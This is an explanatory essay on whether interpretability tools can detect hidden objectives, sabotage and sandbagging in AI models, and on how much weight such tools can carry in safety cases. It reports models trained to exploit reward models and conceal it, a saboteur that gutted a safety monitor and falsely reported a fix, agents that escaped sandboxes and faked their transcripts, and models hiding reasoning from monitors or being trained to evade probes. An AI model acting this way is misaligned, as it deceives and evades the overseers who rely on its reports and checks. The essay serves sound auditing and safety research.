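Which method does better can depend on the score used. In October 2026, *Slaying the Hydra* compared two newer methods, JuntaLearner and MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr did better on the first of two scores, mostly because its circuits overshot. On the second, where perfect circuits would total 12 points, JuntaLearner got 9.1 and MAttr got 1.0.

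A community competition had already improved on MIB's original results. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that averaging the rankings from several methods improved the first score, and that discarding connections whose effect switched between positive and negative improved the second. But they give no score for any of the new entries on the network with the known circuit, the only one that could show whether the circuits were right.

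MIB's second track tests how well methods find where a model keeps a concept, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If a researcher replaces the supposed carry with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, the model's answer should change from 42 to 32. A method that learns from examples of the concept generally did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. Even the method that learns from examples got the predicted answer from Gemma 2 2B only 35% of the time at its best layer. The method may have missed the carry, or Gemma may not add by carrying. The "known" answer is partly a guess, because the researchers only hypothesised that the model uses this algorithm.

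Arad and colleagues report large gains on this track from more flexible, non-linear matches between concepts and activations. Some caution is warranted, since a sufficiently flexible match can also succeed on a network with random weights.

### The hidden objective

Auditors usually care more about whether a model has a dangerous aim than about its connections. In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a secret objective, then asked four teams to investigate the model without knowing the objective. The researchers called this an *auditing game*.

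The objective was to get high scores from a *reward model*, the program that scores a chatbot's replies during training in place of human judges. Marks's team first trained the language model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. A user might notice needless decimal places or an unexpected film recommendation, but the auditing teams had to find the objective behind them.

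Three of the four teams succeeded. They had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only send the model messages and read the replies. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The result suggests that access to the weights and data helps, but it doesn't show how much interpretability added, because every team with the weights could also search the training data for documents that described the model's biases.

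Text alone could also give the model away. The researchers tried making it write the user's next message, which revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a description of the assistant, which did so in 11.4%. These figures come from Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, who rebuilt the model that December on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. (A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show some behaviour.)

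After the final stage of training, the open version almost never revealed its planted behaviour to an automated questioner, even one that knew the answer, and both of the tricks that had worked on the original failed. Sheshadri and colleagues then used an ordinary autoencoder that, unlike the one in the original game, had not been trained on the documents about reward models. One of the 20 most active features at the start of the assistant's replies fired when the model exploited a bias, whether by adding a country's population in brackets or by urging the user to vote. The same feature also fired on the documents.

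In the original Llama, however, the feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology, so its usual label wouldn't have pointed to the objective. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. They didn't run a new game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team without that knowledge.

### Saboteurs and sandbaggers

An audit's success depends heavily on whether the model hides its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the service was fixed.

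Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, classified all five models correctly within two hours. An automated agent had tested each model and produced about 2,100 transcripts. On its own, the agent flagged only one saboteur, because averaging scores over thousands of transcripts hid the few damning ones. Bowman found the others by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

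The audit used only the models' behaviour, so all it shows about interpretability is that it may not be needed in an easy case like this one, where nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. The sample is also tiny. A procedure that caught only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in 20.

A month earlier, auditors had struggled with a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on tests of ability under certain conditions. The auditors could question the models, examine their activations and train them further, but they couldn't reliably identify the sandbaggers. Further training sometimes exposed hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which made false alarms likely. In a forum post, *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the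 team adds that some methods may have worked only on models with an internal concept of themselves as sandbagging, which a real sandbagger might lack.

### Success rates with and without internals

Human auditors can't repeat a blind audit of the same model, because they know the answer after the first one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which starts afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia. For each behaviour, they trained the model either on documents describing it or on conversations showing it, then used one of two methods to teach the model not to confess. This produced 56 models, and the investigator examined each one 16 times with each set of tools. The scoring was generous, because the investigator could make ten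 guesses and any one of them could count as a success.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied fragments of text for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed the target's activations helped much less, and only on the easiest models.

| How researchers planted the behaviour | How well the model resisted confessing | Average effect of internal tools |
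|---|---|---|
| Documents | Less well | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Less well | Almost none |
| Documents | Better | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Better | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

Internal tools sometimes helped. One model criticised AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. In one version, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using chat and in 8 using an autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But it found the behaviour in 15 attempts with each of two text-based tools.

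In other cases, the investigator failed to use good evidence. An autoencoder applied to a model that cheats on programming tests showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a better one may close some of the gap. The benchmark measures the tool and its user together, which is what an auditor needs to know but can understate how useful the tool is.

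In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a tool finds inside a model from what anyone could learn by asking the model. They trained 720 small Gemma models to answer yes or no by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the rule might depend on whether oversight is low and logging is off, while eight other facts don't matter. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest weren't trained to explain it. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

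| What the investigator saw | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Also the best gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Also autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Also a traced circuit | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When a model was honest, asking it worked best. Otherwise, the gradient method, which estimates how much each fact affected the decision, added about four or five points. Autoencoders and circuit tracing added nothing reliable. Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what the tools measure. They found that autoencoder scores were no better than chance at showing which facts mattered to the rule.

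A simple program that saw only the ten decisions, but was told that the rule was a decision tree, scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost the same as the best internal method. Even the gradient method's lead looks modest by comparison. A real auditor wouldn't be told the rule's form, but the result shows how much a good guess about it can help.

### The traces of narrow training

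Researchers usually plant a behaviour by *narrow finetuning*, which means training a finished model further on data about one subject. In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this leaves traces throughout the model's activations, even when the model processes text unrelated to the subject.

Researchers ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after finetuning and averaged the differences in its activations for the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words, and also added them to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. Finetuning on nothing but lists of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. When the researchers asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply with the averages added was about cat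 coffee.

An AI investigator with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models after at most five questions. An investigator without it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A method that does well on planted behaviours may therefore be detecting traces of the training used to plant them.

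The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can predict the documents a little better by always favouring baking. When Minder and colleagues removed the common direction from the activations, the models got worse at predicting their finetuning documents, and two out of three got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training reduced the traces, and when there was as much unrelated text as finetuning text, the investigators mostly failed. But in one Llama model, the mixing also weakened the planted belief.

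This method needs a copy of the model from before the finetuning. A company has one, but an outsider often doesn't.

### Making planted behaviours more realistic

Mixing in other data was a less dependable remedy than it had seemed. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in models, such as bringing up submarines in any conversation about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that every version of a quirk appeared about equally often. Any remaining difference in detection had to come from something other than how strongly the model showed the quirk.

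The differences were large. One tool was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing in unrelated data made models substantially harder for the oracle to read in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about the same in four. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into data from one stage of the model's original training, usually produced models that were among the hardest to read.

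Another way to make the quirks hard to find took far fewer resources. The researchers had a model with a quirk write replies, then trained a different model on them. The oracle identified the quirk in 41.1% of tests on the original models but only 16.3% on the models trained on their replies. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that the latter learned from more natural text and so didn't pick up the traces. All their models had about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

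Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make some tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that their written reasoning had become easy to tell from the original Gemma's. Retraining the models with *preference training*, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another, repaired much of the damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most general ability.

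So *Pando*'s poor result for the logit lens may partly reflect damaged models. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, where the lens revealed more about a quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. These are correlations, and the training method could affect both how much a model keeps and how much the lens reveals. They also suggest that making a test more realistic can sometimes make it easier, because repairing a damaged model can remove an unfair handicap, even though removing the traces of narrow training takes away an unfair advantage.

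Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend preference training followed by a compromise between the two sets of weights:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights.

The planted behaviour is at full strength at *q* = 1 and absent at *q* = 0. The researcher looks for a value in between that keeps the behaviour with as little damage as possible.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

A more direct answer to the objection is to test methods on behaviours that arose on their own. In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues tried this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, using a method that doesn't read activations. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small, random share of the adjustable parameters change. A model that already has the tendency should pick up the behaviour more easily than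 one that has to learn it from scratch.

An earlier search through a large number of prompts had found that the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on each behaviour with 5% of its parameters free to change and again with all of them free, then divided the first score by the second. The ratio was 0.64 for false claims of running code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The method also detected Gemma 3 27B's tendency to express distress in long conversations, which comparable Qwen and OLMo models don't share.

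The auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it this way, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit. If too many parameters are free to change, every model learns the behaviour and the difference between models disappears.

A detection rate from any of these tests is specific to the kind of model tested. AuditBench's 58.0% covers 14 behaviours that researchers planted in Llama in a few particular ways, and the *Lottery* results suggest that planting them differently would change the rate. A safety argument could use such a rate for threats that closely resemble the planted ones. Nobody can calculate one for behaviours that arise in ordinary training, because nobody knows how many of those a model has. Testing on Gemma's distress and Qwen's invented code runs helps, but researchers could choose these cases only because somebody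 had already found them, so a behaviour that every current method misses would never get into the test.

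## Safety cases: how much weight interpretability can carry

A company deciding whether to release a model has to use whatever detection rates it has, even if they all come from planted behaviours. It can set out its reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from older dangerous industries. Britain began requiring a safety case for every offshore installation after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988.

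A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. On an oil platform, the claim might be that the crew can escape a fire, and the evidence might be a timed drill. The argument then has to explain why a drill on a calm afternoon is a good guide to a fire at night. For an AI model, the evidence might be that a probe for deception detected none during testing. The argument then has to explain why that result is a good guide to how the model will behave in deployment.

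### From a quiet probe to a safe model

Suppose a company wants a model to maintain its software and claims that the model is very unlikely to sabotage the work. Its interpretability team looks inside the model for an intention to sabotage and finds none. Inferring the claim from that finding takes five steps.

| Step in the argument | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The tool detects an intention to sabotage | Blind tests on models with a planted intention, including some trained to hide it, plus comparisons with random networks and simpler methods |
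| The tool works on this model | The same tests on copies of this model, and behaviours that arose in it without planting |
| The team applied the tool thoroughly | A record of the tasks, prompts and layers it covered |
| The tool found nothing | An alarm threshold fixed in advance, and a list of every alarm with the reason for dismissing it |
| So the model probably has no such intention | The tool's rates of missed cases and false alarms, and an estimate of how likely the intention was beforehand |

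Auditing games provide mixed evidence for the top row, because tools that read a model's internals often added little to ordinary questioning. Showing that a tool works on one particular model is harder still. The team can plant sabotage in a copy of the model and see whether the tool finds it, but that only tests the tool on another planted behaviour.

A safety case should also disclose whether anyone used the probe while training the model. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post by a developer of activation probes, cites an experiment in which Bailey's team reduced a probe's *recall*, the share of real cases it catches, to zero. The team needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training. Outside attackers rarely have either, but the company has both. If the company trains the model until the probe no longer detects the intention, the training may have hidden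 the intention from the probe instead of removing it.

How thorough a test is depends on which situations it covers as well as how many. A model that would sabotage only a safety monitor will show no sign of this in a thousand conversations about recipes. A sparse autoencoder can also miss cases it should catch. Lan and colleagues list *feature absorption* as one pitfall, where a feature fails to fire on some examples of its own concept. For example, a "lying" feature might not fire on a lie about tax because a narrower "tax fraud" feature fires instead. They recommend measuring the feature's recall and using interventions to check whether absorption explains the misses.

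Even a report that a probe detected nothing depends on how high someone decided the probe's score must be to count as an alarm. If the team sets this threshold after seeing the scores, it can make almost any model pass.

### What a clean result is worth

If 100 of 1,000 models have the dangerous property, the probability that a given model has it before any test, called the *prior*, is 10%. A tool that catches 80% of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless ones would miss 20 dangerous models and clear 855 of the 900 harmless ones. So 20 of the 875 models with a clean result would be dangerous, or about 2.3%.

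In symbols, if *p* is the prior, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the probability that a model with a clean result is dangerous is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Now suppose that the 80% came from planted behaviours, and that the tool catches only 30% of dangerous models of the kind the company actually has. It misses 70 of the 100 dangerous models, so after a clean result the probability that the model is dangerous is 70/925, or 7.6%, close to what it was before the test. If the company can't tell which detection rate applies and thinks the two equally likely, the probability is 5%.

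A second test can help a great deal, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes.

| Tests with a clean result | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One that detects 80% | 2.3% |
| One that detects 30% | 7.6% |
| One that detects nothing | 10.5% |
| Two that each detect 80%, independently | 0.5% |
| Two that each detect 80% and always agree | 2.3% |
| Two that each detect 80% and share a blind spot | 1.3% |

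In the last row, neither test can detect 10 of the 100 dangerous models, though the tests' errors are otherwise independent. Those 10 models account for nearly all the remaining risk, and a third test with the same blind spot would miss them too. The probe that detects no dangerous models still raises false alarms on some harmless ones, so a model that triggers no alarm is slightly more likely to be dangerous than it seemed before the test.

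The prior is the least certain number in this calculation. If the prior probability that a model has dangerous aims is 1%, one clean result from a tool with an 80% detection rate lowers it to 0.2%. If the prior is 50%, the same result lowers it to 17%. People who disagree about how likely AI systems are to develop dangerous aims will therefore draw very different conclusions from the same clean result, and no improvement in the tool's published score will settle that disagreement.

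Lowering the probability that a model is a saboteur from a prior of 10% to 0.1% with a single test would take a detection rate of about 99.1%. To be 95% confident that a tool catches at least 99% of saboteurs, testers could try it on 299 independently prepared ones, and it would have to catch them all. For comparison, AuditBench covers 14 planted behaviours.

### What developers have published

In November 2024, Anthropic published sketches of three possible components of a safety case for models more dangerous than the ones it had at the time. One relied on interpretability, one on security measures that would work even against a hostile model, and one on an analysis of what the model's training rewarded. The sketches were hypothetical and assumed further technical progress.

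Interpretability has since played a smaller role in *system cards*, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. The best-known example is Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Henry reports that Anthropic tested the model in 100 scenarios meant to lure it into misbehaving. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it said that it suspected a test. It might have avoided misbehaving because it was well behaved or because it recognised that it was being tested.

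Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. They found some by contrasting a sentence that introduced a scenario as fictional with one that introduced it as real. Steering the model away from these directions made it mention tests less often. Steering away from some of them also brought back the misaligned actions, at rates of up to 8 or 9%, although most settings gave between 0 and 5%. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so these changes weren't just the result of disturbing the network.

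Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe this as a case where the ability to evaluate a frontier model broke and interpretability researchers fixed it, though they call the fix partial. They put the hidden rate at roughly 8%, near the top of the range. Anthropic drew a milder conclusion. According to Henry, the company thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and even with the most damaging steering the model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%. The experiment shows that nobody should have taken the zero at face value, but it doesn't establish how often the model would misbehave in real use, because steering puts the model into a state it might never reach by itself.

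Anthropic used a newer method, natural language autoencoders, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method trains two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

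A readable description calls for care because it is easier to believe than a list of features. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so a sentence that misled people would score just as well if it helped the second model rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies in other ways, including with different interpretability techniques and altered prompts. They also found that AI investigators with these descriptions did better than baselines at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data. This is encouraging because three of the four human teams in Anthropic's earlier auditing game had the training data to search.

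Interpretability researchers have also helped investigate incidents. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says his team at Anthropic has put significant effort into finding out why Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

OpenAI had a similar incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Staff from Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete them. Roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakery, all of it small in scale. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and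 "mechanistic" and found none of these words. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

| Case | What interpretability contributed | Part in a decision | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Evidence that a perfect test score partly reflected suspicion of tests | Qualified a reassuring result, and Anthropic released the model | The technique, on open-weight models |
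| Claude Opus 4.6 | Signs of unspoken suspicion, and help in diagnosing other behaviour | Added information to the audit before release | The technique, with released code and versions for open models |
| Claude's cybersecurity incidents | Help in finding causes | Added information after the event | Anthropic's published account, but not the activations |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident | Nothing, as far as the reports show | None | Transcripts, for the invited investigators |

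In the two Claude audits, interpretability mattered because researchers found something. To support the sabotage argument, researchers would have to find nothing and have good reason to think their tool would have revealed a problem if one existed, and none of these cases provides that evidence.

The last column is also a problem for anyone judging a safety case from outside. Henry quotes a November 2026 lecture in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that the evidence for forecasting the next few months is "closely held proprietary information". Henry's partial answer is to give a smaller open-weight model the same inputs and read its activations instead. This could reveal something about the inputs, such as that they look like a test, but it would be a poor way to find an intention that only the larger model has.

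### The argument over reliance

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most prominent case for interpretability in an April 2025 essay. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. If that worked, a developer could check a model for a tendency to lie or seek power before release, without waiting for the model to act on it.

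In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied a month later that the whole approach was probably a mistake. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could explain the model, they argued, developers could presumably have built something far smaller. Any explanation short enough to understand therefore leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

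They also reviewed the field's record and judged the returns "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is DeepMind's 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to perform one task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott judge interpretability's record too harshly. They write as if saliency maps in general had failed the test with random weights, but plain gradients passed it. Induction heads and curve detectors have also survived a good deal of checking. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases is much stronger, at least as an objection to a claim that a model is safe. If a model handles a million tasks a day, an explanation that covers 99.9% of what it does leaves a thousand tasks a day unexplained.

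Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, which looks for directions that represent broad concepts such as honesty instead of tracing circuits. The Sonnet 4.5 result fits their view fairly well, because it used simple directions of this kind. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) likewise pointed out that simple steering had worked better in that work than more complex methods. But a direction for honesty is a short summary of a very large model, so it can miss unusual cases too. Anyone who relied on it in a safety case would still have to measure its detection rate.

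Nanda had taken a position between the two in a May 2025 essay. He argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, but he didn't expect methods that look only at behaviour to be highly reliable either. He still thought interpretability was worth having as one of several layers of defence. Henry quotes him as saying that it adds value "so long as it has some signal and is de-correlated", even if it misses many things.

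The second condition accounts for the difference between 0.5% and 2.3% in the table of clean results. Reading a model's activations and reading its written reasoning can both miss the same attack, even though they look like fairly different tests, since a model could leave a plan out of its text and still have to represent it. If a model sincerely believes that it is in a simulation, it may attack a real company without intending to deceive anyone. A deception probe then has nothing to detect, and the written reasoning looks innocent. The only way to find out how often two monitors fail together is to run both on the same known cases and count the ones both miss. If a safety case multiplies their miss rates without this count, the result is a guess.

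By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up reverse-engineering whole networks as its main goal. In the new approach, Nanda, Engels and colleagues start from a safety problem and look for a *proxy task*, a measurable task that stands in for it. Before choosing one, they ask whether success on it would change their minds about progress on the larger problem. They then try the simplest method that might work.

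They applied this test to their own work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 they improved their scores on measures such as reconstruction error, but couldn't say how low the error had to be or what a small improvement meant. They learned more from testing autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data. This change helps safety cases because the result of a detection task, unlike a reconstruction error, can be used directly in the calculation above.

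One commenter objected that people can seldom plan important discoveries in this way, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin working out in advance how their theories would change the world. The objection may well be right about science, but it doesn't help a company that has to write a safety case this year.

### When models write less down

Developers now rely heavily on monitors that read what an AI agent does and the reasoning it writes along the way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has documented in 2026 how this evidence is getting worse. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews and found more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. It concluded that existing techniques largely work on today's systems, but that newer techniques aren't mature enough to make up for the expected losses. The experts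 disagreed about several things, including whether staged temptations like those in the Sonnet 4.5 tests provide any meaningful evidence.

Seven months later, AISI had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 gives an example in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest problems earlier models had solved this way. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands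 of words.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) judges that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Interpretability is the obvious candidate, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thinks it could one day match or exceed the monitoring of written reasoning but doesn't yet. The Forum advises developers, other things being equal, to prefer designs that require a model to write out long chains of reasoning. Its caution carries some weight because the Forum has good reason to want a technical replacement.

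Lindsey treats the same trend as a reason to hurry. For years his team's main aim was to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts. In December 2026 he announced that the team had shifted substantially towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding its causes. He cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so developers need to understand what their training has changed.

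His argument is a good reason to do the research, but it isn't evidence that the methods work. A company would be wrong to give a probe more weight in a safety case just because the model's written reasoning had become less informative.

A monitor that runs all the time has an advantage over a single scan before release. Suppose it catches only 30% of attempts at sabotage, and the model makes ten attempts. If the monitor has an independent chance of catching each one, the probability of missing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But if the monitor always misses a certain kind of sabotage, it would miss all ten attempts of that kind. False alarms also accumulate. A 5% rate might be tolerable for an audit, but it would produce 50,000 alarms in a million ordinary tasks. The company would have to raise the threshold for an alarm, which would lower the detection rate.

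### What each use has to prove

The evidence an interpretability tool needs depends on what people do with its output. An auditor who wants leads can tolerate a lot of error. If only 1% of models have the dangerous property, and the tool has the 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate used above, about one alarm in seven will be real. The tool is still useful if checking an alarm takes an afternoon. An autoencoder feature with a doubtful label, or a possibly invented description of an activation, can also suggest a question nobody had thought to ask.

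Confirming a suspected problem takes more evidence. The researcher already has a reason for suspicion, such as a strange transcript, and wants to know what caused it. She needs an intervention that changes the behaviour, a control such as random directions, and a way to exclude rival explanations. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment had the first two but was weaker on the third, because a direction built from "fictional" and "real" might represent things other than the suspicion of being tested. The researchers partly addressed this by trying several directions.

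To certify that a problem is absent, a company has to establish every row of the sabotage argument, and the published detection rates are too low for that. The best tool in AuditBench succeeded only 58% of the time. If that rate carried over to real saboteurs, with the same 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result would reduce a 10% risk to 4.7%.

A company can still put weaker findings into a safety case if it words them accurately. It might write that a probe caught 40 of 50 saboteurs planted in copies of the model, and raised no alarm in 10,000 tasks like those the model will do. It shouldn't shorten this to "we found no deceptive intent". A reviewer can check how much the argument depends on such a finding by rereading it with the finding removed. If the remaining evidence, such as restrictions on what the model can do and human review of its code, still justifies the release, the probe is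 an extra precaution. If it doesn't, the company is relying on the probe to justify the release, and the reviewer should ask for the detection rate on this model.
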